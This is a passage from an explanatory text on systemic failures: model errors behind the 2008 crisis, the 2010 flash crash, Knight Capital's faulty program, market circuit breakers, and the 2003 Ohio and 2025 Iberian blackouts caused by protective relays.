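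However, the data cover only loans that lenders sold, so these loans can't be compared directly with ones that lenders kept. Anything else that worsened lending standards in the same years could also produce a similar trend, and default models have failed in periods with almost no private securitisation. Keys and others partly make up for the missing comparison. They found that loans with a better chance of being sold defaulted more often than otherwise similar loans.

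The general problem is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas. A relationship in past data can break down once people change their behaviour, including in response to a policy or model that relies on it. A borrower with a credit score of 620 was a worse risk when no loan officer had also questioned them. The published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported ones pointed to a weaker borrower.

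Ordinary testing would not have caught this in time, because the model fitted the data from its own period well. Adding data from earlier years could even have made the forecasts worse, because it would have included more loans from when lenders screened borrowers carefully. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, when the securities were already losing value.

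### Trading limits that loosen in calm markets

Value-at-risk limits can shrink a bank's safety margin in good times. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and must keep its value at risk no higher than its capital. If value at risk is estimated at 10% of its holdings, it can hold assets worth 100. After a few quiet years the estimate drops to 5%, and the bank can hold 200. Then prices fall by 1%. The bank loses 2, leaving capital of 8, and the estimate returns to 10%. It can now hold only 80, so it must sell 118 of its remaining 198, even though the market is no more volatile than it was at the start.

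The leverage limits that probably forced funds to sell in August 2007 work in a similar way, but a value-at-risk limit also tightens when prices become more volatile. Selling can therefore lead to more selling by raising volatility as well as by causing losses.

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) named this kind of danger "endogenous risk", meaning risk from shocks that arise or grow within a system rather than reach it from outside. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that the operators closed it for more than 18 months. The engineers had expected the small sideways push of each footstep to cancel out across the crowd. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same time to keep their balance, which pushed it further. In later tests, the swaying changed little as the number of people rose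 to 156, then became much worse when ten more were added.

Danielsson and Shin argue that risk managers make the same mistake when they treat price movements like the weather, because their own trades help move prices. Some regulators already understood this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Enforcing it might have made insurers sell shares into a falling market.

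Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, model banks that are indifferent to risk and sell only because of their value-at-risk limits. While the banks have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and volatility stays below the level that news alone would produce. As capital runs down, volatility climbs far above that level. Unrelated assets begin to rise and fall together because the same banks are selling all of them. Calm years therefore produce low estimates of both volatility and correlation, which allow the banks to take larger positions.

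The model shows that prudent limits could worsen a crisis, but it does not measure how much they did so in 2008. Danielsson and colleagues cite evidence that large financial firms cut their borrowing aggressively during the crisis. But lenders were also demanding more collateral, which would have forced many of the same sales even without value-at-risk limits.

### Safer banks in a more fragile system

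The economist Andrew Haldane and the ecologist Robert May argued that spreading risk can make each bank safer but the banking system more fragile. They drew on simplified models of food webs and infectious disease.

Suppose there are ten banks, each with capital equal to 10% of its assets, and ten kinds of asset. Each kind has an independent 10% chance of losing 30% of its value in a given year. If each bank holds a different kind, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.16%. Now suppose every bank spreads its money equally across all ten kinds. A loss on one kind then costs a bank only 3% of its assets, so it fails only if at least four kinds lose value in the same year, and its chance of failing drops to about 1.3%. But all ten banks now own the same portfolio, so the chance that they all fail together rises from one in ten billion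 to about 1.3%.

Diversification still reduces the average number of failures by almost 90% in this example. It does more harm than good only if losing all ten banks at once is more than about 80 times as bad as losing one. That is possible, because healthy banks can take over the customers of one failed bank, but no healthy banks are left if all ten fail.

Critics questioned how far such simple models can guide policy. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, the physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical validation first and compared relying on a toy model to flying in a paper plane the size of a 747. In simulations by Paulin and colleagues, overlapping portfolios sometimes made markets more stable, which is another reason for caution.

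The crisis only partly fits the argument. The four firms with the largest CDO losses mentioned above lost $115 billion in total, so securitisation had left a great deal of risk concentrated in a few places. However, these firms held the same kind of asset and suffered their losses at the same time.

### Whether the models were to blame

*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) called the Gaussian copula "the formula that killed Wall Street" and focused on David X. Li, the analyst who introduced copulas to credit modelling. Others blamed incentives, borrowing and fraud.

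MacKenzie and Spears argue that the formula alone did not cause the crisis. Derivatives traders who used it every day lost money, sometimes about a billion dollars at a single bank, but a global bank can survive a loss of that size. The catastrophic losses came from mortgage CDOs, for which the rating agencies had only partly adopted Li's version of the model. The agencies' separate rating groups, default estimates based on years of rising house prices, and low assumed correlations did much more damage than Li's mathematics.

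Most of the specialists did not trust the formula either. Before the crisis, four of the five modellers who gave MacKenzie and Spears their opinion of it were critical. They kept using it largely because of bonuses. Traders wanted to count the expected profit on a ten-year deal in the year they made it, and accountants would agree only if the valuation came from the standard model. Many banks also sent prices for hypothetical CDOs to a monthly service, which let their accountants check how far the bank's prices were from the average. J.P. Morgan developed the version that became standard, but adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else had. Pay and accounting practices thus sustained a monoculture, a population of decision-makers that rely on the same or very similar models.

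Other people exploited the rating models deliberately. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's software and check whether a planned CDO would earn the desired ratings. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean that investors see high risk, so these programs tended to pick the securities whose risk the rating model most underestimated. The model's errors therefore did not cancel out across CDOs. One firm that managed mortgage CDOs had no correlation model of its own, and a senior figure there gave an interviewer a blank stare when asked which one the firm used.

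The best-documented kind of fraud added too few defaults to explain the failed forecasts. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7% to 14% of the loans studied. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. Even at 14%, that would raise total defaults by only about 10%, while defaults on the 2004 loans were more than double the number predicted. False statements about income, which are easiest to make on loans with little documentation, may have added a good deal more.

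Heavy borrowing is a stronger rival explanation, since a bank with more capital can survive a larger loss. But borrowing depended partly on the models. The international capital guidelines known as Basel II based a bank's required capital partly on credit ratings and the bank's own default models, so an optimistic forecast could also justify more debt. Lenders and traders would have had reasons to take too much risk even without these models, but they would have found it much harder to sell so many bad loans to cautious investors without AAA ratings. The rating agencies applied the same mistaken assumptions to one pool after another.

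## The flash crash of May 2010 and the circuit breakers that followed

The flash crash of Thursday 6 May 2010 began and ended within 40 minutes, whereas the vulnerability behind the 2008 crisis took about a decade to build up. The Dow fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, but soon after 3 p.m. most prices were back near their level before the plunge. US regulators singled out one trading program as the trigger, and that program did what its user had set it to do.

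### From the first sale to the recovery

In September 2010, staff of the CFTC and the SEC published a joint reconstruction of the day's events. It relied partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Prices had been volatile all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically. The regulators did not name the company, but according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

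At first, buyers absorbed the selling. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold most positions only briefly. Others were arbitrageurs, whose trades spread the selling to the stock market, as in 1987. By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but the joint report found that their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

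This resale mattered because the sell program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the next minute. Each minute, the program then sells 9% of (10,000 + m × the number it sold in the previous minute), so the feedback factor k is 0.09m. If each contract trades once, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each trades ten times, they climb towards 9,000 a minute, even though no more investors want to buy. Nobody has published a figure for m on the day of the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

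By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told Congress that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The E-mini's price moves in steps of a quarter of a point, and that week about 500 contracts were usually available at the best price. If that many had been available at every step, selling 1,100 contracts would have moved the price about two steps instead of 51.

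The fall triggered the exchange's automatic check, Stop Logic. Many investors place stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can set off the next. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then reopened with an auction at about 1,056.5, and the price rose by more than 40 points. By 3:08 the price was almost back to its level before the plunge.

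Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop orders. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but someone who had sold at half price still bore the loss because the price had moved by less than 60%.

### What high-frequency traders did and did not change

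Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. An intermediary's end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its minute-by-minute position had to stay close to its end-of-day position. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers. They based these labels only on trading from 3 to 5 May, so an account's conduct during the crash could not affect its classification.

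The 16 accounts made up 34% of trading volume on the first three days and 29% on the day of the crash. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, accounts that were large net sellers that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than large net buyers bought, more than eight times the 16 accounts' largest combined position. Other short-term traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

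Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, including price changes over the previous 20 seconds. They then tested whether this relationship was different while prices were falling. Only one of the estimated price effects differed significantly for high-frequency traders, while several did for market makers.

High-frequency traders kept to an aggressive pattern. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell, but 58% of those just before the price rose a step and only 15% of those just after. They tended to buy the last contracts at the old price. Before a fall, they likewise tended to sell to the last buyers at the old price. The proportions on 6 May were similar. Shortly before the pause, they also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the decline, while the price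 dropped much further. Rules that had caused no visible trouble for three days thus added to the selling when buyers were scarce. A firm that tested its program on those three days would have had little reason to change it.

The finding of no change is weaker than it sounds. The fall lasted only 13 minutes, so the test could miss small changes. The test also treats the 16 accounts as one, so it could miss a firm that stopped trading if others carried on. The records leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they cannot show who cancelled an offer to buy.

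### The sell program, spoofing and the missing buyers

When the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The three usual explanations do seem to account for different parts of the afternoon.

The sell program fits the timing and direction of the fall, and it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. But its 75,000 contracts were less than 1.6% of the day's volume, and it sold about 40,000 of them in a few minutes after the pause, while the price was rising. Even the method that Kyle and Obizhaeva used to explain half of the 1987 crash predicts that an order of this size would lower the price by only about 0.6%, far less than the actual fall of about 5%. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that it never sold directly to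 standing buyers but waited for buyers to accept its offers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash his program kept up to $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market that he meant to cancel. Those orders could have discouraged buyers for much of the day. However, according to the CFTC, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., five minutes before the price reached its lowest point, so it cannot directly explain the final plunge.

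The disappearance of buyers best explains the depth of the fall. It accounts for the 51-step drop and for the absurd prices in some shares even after futures had begun to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues cite theoretical work in which professional intermediaries keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden large sale, because staying ready for one is expensive. But the lack of buyers doesn't explain what triggered the fall. The combined evidence suggests that a large order reached an already thin market and filled intermediaries' willingness to hold more, so a little further selling was enough to move prices a long way. Spoofing may have made the market thinner, but nobody has shown by how much.

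### Knight Capital's faulty program

A more familiar kind of failure occurred two years later at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

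On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server with that signal. The server did not register when these orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

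Knight had time to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the disabled function, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While looking for the fault, staff turned an error on one server into a common-cause failure by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

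The loss left Knight short of capital, and it merged with a competitor within a year, but the market as a whole kept working. The prices of 37 shares moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half of the trading in them, so other investors did gain or lose from the error. But the loss was unlikely to spread, because Knight's purchases and short sales nearly balanced, putting little pressure on the market overall, and because a fall in one of these shares did not oblige other firms to sell.

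Better controls at Knight would probably have prevented its loss. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to block erroneous orders before they reach the market. The SEC had adopted the rule six months after the flash crash, and this was the first case under it. It is much less clear that such controls would have stopped the flash crash, because the sell program was carrying out a genuine order.

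### How price bands and market-wide halts work

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988 in response to the 1987 crash. Prices did not fall far enough on 6 May 2010 to trigger one. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), a commentary by the stock exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

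Under the rules adopted in 2012, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Price bands, officially called limit up-limit down, apply to one share or fund at a time. The band extends a set percentage above and below the security's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $100, it can trade only between $95 and $105. If the market price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price.

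Because the average follows the price, a price band stops sudden moves but not slow ones. A share that lost 1% every minute would stay within 5% of its recent average, and could lose a third of its value in 40 minutes without a pause. Price bands suit a problem like that of May 2010, when prices moved faster than buyers could respond.

### August 2015, when halts added to the disorder

The bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices fell heavily in Asia. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the SEC's research note on that morning. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

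SPY is an exchange-traded fund, or ETF, which holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Market makers keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket through the same kind of arbitrage that links futures to shares. This is difficult when some of the shares in the basket are not trading. The New York Stock Exchange opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For ETFs and similar products, the number of shares on offer near the best price was more than 90% below normal.

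The bands halted trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) also reports that 80% of such products had no halts. A financial adviser told the magazine that stop orders meant to limit his clients' losses to 15% had sold at losses of 30%.

*Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade association, ICI, reports that some securities halted again within a minute of reopening. ICI blamed reopening rules that differed between exchanges. On NYSE Arca, where many ETFs were listed, the reopening price also had to be within a set range of the last trade. Suppose a fund worth 100 last traded at 70, and each auction can raise the price by no more than 10%. If trading halts again after each reopening, the first three auctions produce prices of at most 77, 84.7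 and 93.2, and only the fourth can reach 100. The fund spends 20 minutes in halts, even though anyone could already have calculated its value.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) measured the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell in three funds that track the same index. For SPY and a Vanguard fund, neither of which strayed far from the futures price, the gap was about six times its usual size. Trading in the third, an iShares fund, was halted twice, and between the halts the gap reached more than 250 times its average. News about companies cannot explain the difference, since all three funds hold the same shares. However, a fund with few buyers is also more likely to hit its price band and be halted, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage the halts caused.

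Circuit breakers halted hundreds of funds that morning, but the market-wide halt did not trigger. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2% at its lowest, when SPY was down 7.8%.

### March 2020 and the market-wide halt

Before 2020, the market-wide halt had triggered only once, in 1997. In 2020, it triggered four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread. The times and falls in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and large trading firms produced at the SEC's request.

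| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The halting mechanism worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes after each halt. Staff at the futures exchange still had to stop trading by hand. They learned of each halt on a conference call and acted about a minute later, by which time traders had exchanged about 4,400 more contracts.

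It is harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had their intended effect, noting that second-to-second price movements subsided after each reopening. But three of the halts came in the opening minutes, which are usually the most volatile of the day, so some of that calming would have happened anyway. The group was also judging a system that its own members run. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, found more mixed effects. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but the halts increased trading and brought buyers back to the shares that had fallen most. No study can observe how the same day would have gone without a halt, so the evidence that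 the halts did little harm is better than the evidence that they prevented a larger fall.

### What speed changed and what the recovery depended on

The steepest part of the 2010 fall took half a second, so only another automatic rule could have interrupted it, whereas in 1987 officials could telephone banks overnight and persuade them to keep lending. Speed also made the market seem able to absorb more selling than it could, because the same few thousand contracts could change hands many times in a minute and register as heavy trading. But slower trading alone would not have saved Knight, whose staff had an hour and a half of warnings and then 45 minutes of visible losses.

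A five-second pause was enough for prices to recover in 2010 because the shares were still worth about as much as they had been at 2:30 p.m. Investors with money to spend could see that prices were wrong and needed only a moment to place their orders. The halts of March 2020 lasted 15 minutes each but could not bring prices back, because real bad news had reduced what the shares were worth.

The quick recovery is therefore good evidence that the market could correct a pricing mistake, but weak evidence that it could withstand a real loss. The time of day probably helped too, because prices had recovered almost an hour before the market closed, and funds and lenders generally use closing prices to value holdings and decide how much collateral to demand. If the same plunge had begun at 3:50 p.m., many firms might have faced demands for cash based on the day's lowest prices, and some would have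 had to sell holdings the next morning to meet them.

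## Protective relays and the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

A halted market can reopen within seconds, as the futures market did in May 2010, but engineers have to restart a failed power grid in stages, which takes hours or days. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity on 14 August 2003. On 28 April 2025 about 55 million people lost it, nearly all in Spain and Portugal. Both blackouts were systemic events, and both spread largely through automatic devices that disconnected lines or power stations to protect them.

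### How protecting one line can overload another

A protective relay measures the current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a switch called a circuit breaker, which engineers call tripping, when the readings cross a set limit. A relay is about as simple as an automated decision-maker can be, with a fixed rule and one possible action. It can trip a line in less than a tenth of a second, long before a person could react. Because a burnt-out transformer can take more than a year to replace, tripping is nearly always right for the equipment and usually right for the grid.

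However, the power carried by a tripped line shifts at once to other routes. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and a relay trips any line that carries more than 80 units of power. The city uses 150 units, so each line carries 50. If lightning disables one line, the other two carry 75 each, and neither trips. If demand grows to 162, each line carries 54, and losing one leaves 81 on each of the others. Their relays then trip both lines, and the city loses power.

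The threshold is a total demand of 160, or about 53.3 per line. If demand grows by 1% a year from 150, it crosses the threshold in the seventh year, and no instrument shows the change. Each line still has a third of its capacity free, and each relay would pass any test. Yet one failure would now cause two more, where before it would have caused none, so the feedback factor k can jump instead of rising gradually.

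Grid operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to be able to lose any one of its N components without overloading the rest. They check this by simulating each possible loss, using current information about which lines are in service. Real grids also have safety margins that the example lacks. Many lines can bear a moderate overload for a while, and operators can use that time to change which power stations run, but only if somebody notices the overload.

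### Ohio, 14 August 2003

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility serving much of northern Ohio, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators received no warning of the failure and did not notice it, because a lack of alarms looked the same as an afternoon without problems. At 2:32 another utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators had no alarm for it. Technicians restarted a failed server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed everything. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

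Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines touched trees and short-circuited. These were real faults, and tripping the lines was the correct response. The failures were partly a cascade, because each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines, and power lines sag as they heat up. But the first line was carrying only 44% of its rated limit, and the other two 88% and 93%. The better explanation is that the failures had a common cause, since FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under all three lines.

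Industry rules gave the company 30 minutes after the first loss to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another loss. The second line failed after 26 minutes. Even then, the Task Force estimated, cutting off about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost, might have prevented the wider blackout.

#### An overload that looked like a fault

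At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay tripped Sammis-Star, the last large line into northern Ohio from the southeast. The line had no fault. Its relay was of the most common kind, an impedance relay, which divides voltage by current:

Z = V/I

A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so Z falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. The relay uses Z to sort faults into three zones. The first covers the nearest 80% of the line, where the relay trips without delay. The second reaches slightly past the far end, with a short delay. The third reaches well beyond the line, with a longer delay, as a backup in case another relay fails.

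If the normal voltage and current are each set to 100, Z is 1. A distant short circuit might lower the voltage to 60 and raise the current to 200, which makes Z 0.3. If there is no fault but neighbouring lines have failed, and this line carries a current of 200 at a voltage of 80, Z is 0.4. If the third zone covers every value below 0.45, the relay trips the line in both cases. The delay doesn't prevent the second trip, because an overload outlasts it. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the relay at Sammis-Star worked as designed.

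Sammis-Star tripped an hour after the first tree contact. Three minutes later, two more large lines tripped within eight seconds of each other, and power surged through Michigan, Ontario and New York towards northern Ohio. Relays there tripped line after line in response. The rest of the collapse took about three minutes. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Some areas waited four days for power, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

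The third-zone settings clearly sped up the cascade, and the Task Force concluded that they cut the time in which operators might have contained it. Extra minutes probably wouldn't have helped FirstEnergy much, as it had already missed an hour of warnings, but they might have helped its neighbours. But tripping also stopped the blackout from spreading further. Once the northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, no more power could flow into it, and areas to the south and west kept their power. Most of New England did too, because it had enough generation of its own and automatic equipment quickly cut some demand.

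### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Relays tripped lines in Ohio in 2003 because of low voltage and high current, and tripped power stations in Spain in 2025 because of high voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first caused by overvoltage on the European system.

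Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. A power line absorbs reactive power on balance when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power cannot travel far without large differences in voltage along the way, so every region needs its own means of controlling voltage.

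Spanish rules fixed the ratio between a wind or solar plant's reactive power and its output. Suppose a plant generates 100 units of power and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output drops to 50, it absorbs only 10, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high. If a relay then disconnects the plant, it stops absorbing reactive power, and nearby power lines carry less power. Both changes raise the voltage further. So each trip worsened the high voltage that had caused it and brought other plants closer to their own voltage limits.

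Starting about half an hour before the blackout, voltage and power flows swung back and forth in two episodes of a few minutes each. Bialek attributes the first to the controls of a single renewable plant. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure for damping such swings, which included cutting exports and reconnecting ten idle lines. The swings died down, but the measures raised the voltage by leaving less power on each line. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, had also disconnected some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) because the voltage had dipped during the swings. At 12:32 p.m. the voltage was still within limits.

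| Time | Event in Spain | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar units stop or slow down | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |

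Spain thus lost about 2,700 MW in less than 80 seconds. Over the next few seconds the voltage rose steeply, many more generators tripped, and the peninsula's grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's. The last power link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

By then, the grid had begun automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when demand exceeds supply. The 2003 investigators' modelling suggested that a similar scheme in Ohio might have cut enough demand to limit the cascade. In Spain, load shedding raised the voltage further because the disconnected equipment had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

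#### Margins that had already gone

The final trips took seconds, but most of the conditions behind them had existed for months or years. Grids elsewhere in Europe keep 400-kilovolt lines at or below 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The highest permitted voltage was therefore zero to 5 kilovolts below the level above which plants could disconnect en masse, compared with 15 to 20 under the usual European limit.

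Some plants did not have even that margin, because their owners had set the relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Plants disconnected while the measured transmission voltage was still below 435 kilovolts. Such a setting does no harm while the voltage stays low, and an owner worried about expensive equipment has a reason to choose a cautious setting.

Red Eléctrica relied on conventional power stations to control voltage. Ten were doing so that day, fewer than usual. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that several large generators had met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and that Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for missing them. The operator could also use reactors, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations indicate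 that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Official categories could also miss a danger that developed this quickly. ENTSO-E's grid incident classification counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces an extract from the final report, which states that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Neither this nor the earlier voltage swings counted as a violation, even though Spain had a total blackout.

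#### What remains uncertain

The first minute is the weakest part of the reconstruction. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel's statement that some plant owners had no fault recordings, so investigators could not tell why those units tripped. Rooftop solar panels, which are too small for grid operators to monitor, probably contributed. Data from two makers of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, linked voltage rises to panels switching off. Losing one household panel has little effect on the grid, but thousands with similar trip settings can disconnect together.

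Some commentators blamed renewable energy, often because solar panels lack the heavy spinning machinery whose inertia slows changes in a grid's frequency. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with Europe. Portugal requires renewable plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and none of its generators tripped until 12:33:18, when Spain's voltage was already out of control. Portugal also kept to a lower voltage limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its rule for renewables, but it does show that a large share of wind and solar power need not lead to this kind of failure.

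One of the main remedies is more automation. The panel recommended that reactors switch automatically and that wind and solar plants absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. The plants would then counteract a disturbance that they could have made worse under the old rule. Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. In April 2026 Spain's competition and energy regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, and by August it had announced no results.

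### Networks that depend on each other

In both blackouts, the grid depended on computers and telecommunications, which also need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) studied networks that depend on each other in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*. Their example was Italy's blackout of September 2003, in which power station failures disabled communication equipment and, by their account, this led to more power station failures.

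In their model, every node in one network depends on one node in the other, and both fail if either does. A node also fails if it loses contact with the main connected part of its own network. Suppose links are random, with an average of c per node, and an accident leaves a share p of the nodes in place. P is the share still working once all further failures have run their course. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the working part is e^(−cP), so for a single network:

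P = p(1 − e^(−cP))

With two interdependent networks, a node and its partner must both stay connected, so the term in brackets is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−cP))²

If c is 4, the working core of a single network shrinks gradually as an accident removes more nodes, and disappears when 75% are gone. Two interdependent networks fail completely once an accident removes about 39% of the nodes. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops from 31% to zero. The same damage to a single network would leave about 54% working.

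The result became a standard illustration of how networks that look safe separately can be fragile when combined, but it describes an abstract network, not a power grid. In the model, a node works as long as it is connected, whereas a well-connected line in a real grid can still trip because of an overload that began hundreds of kilometres away. Real control centres also have batteries and generators, so losing mains power does not disable them immediately.

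In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) tested how much such details matter. They linked a communications network to a simulation of power flow in a grid. Failures could spread through the link, but it also carried information that operators could use to limit a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of the simulation, more interdependence made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simpler model predicts.

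The two blackouts support the critics more than the model. FirstEnergy's alarm failure left operators uninformed but did not trip any lines. In Spain and Portugal, the dependence appeared mostly during the recovery. Power Magazine reported that voice communication failures at local distribution companies and power plants slowed the restart. The panel recommended that key companies have at least 24 hours of communications that do not rely on public networks.

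### Whether such accidents are normal

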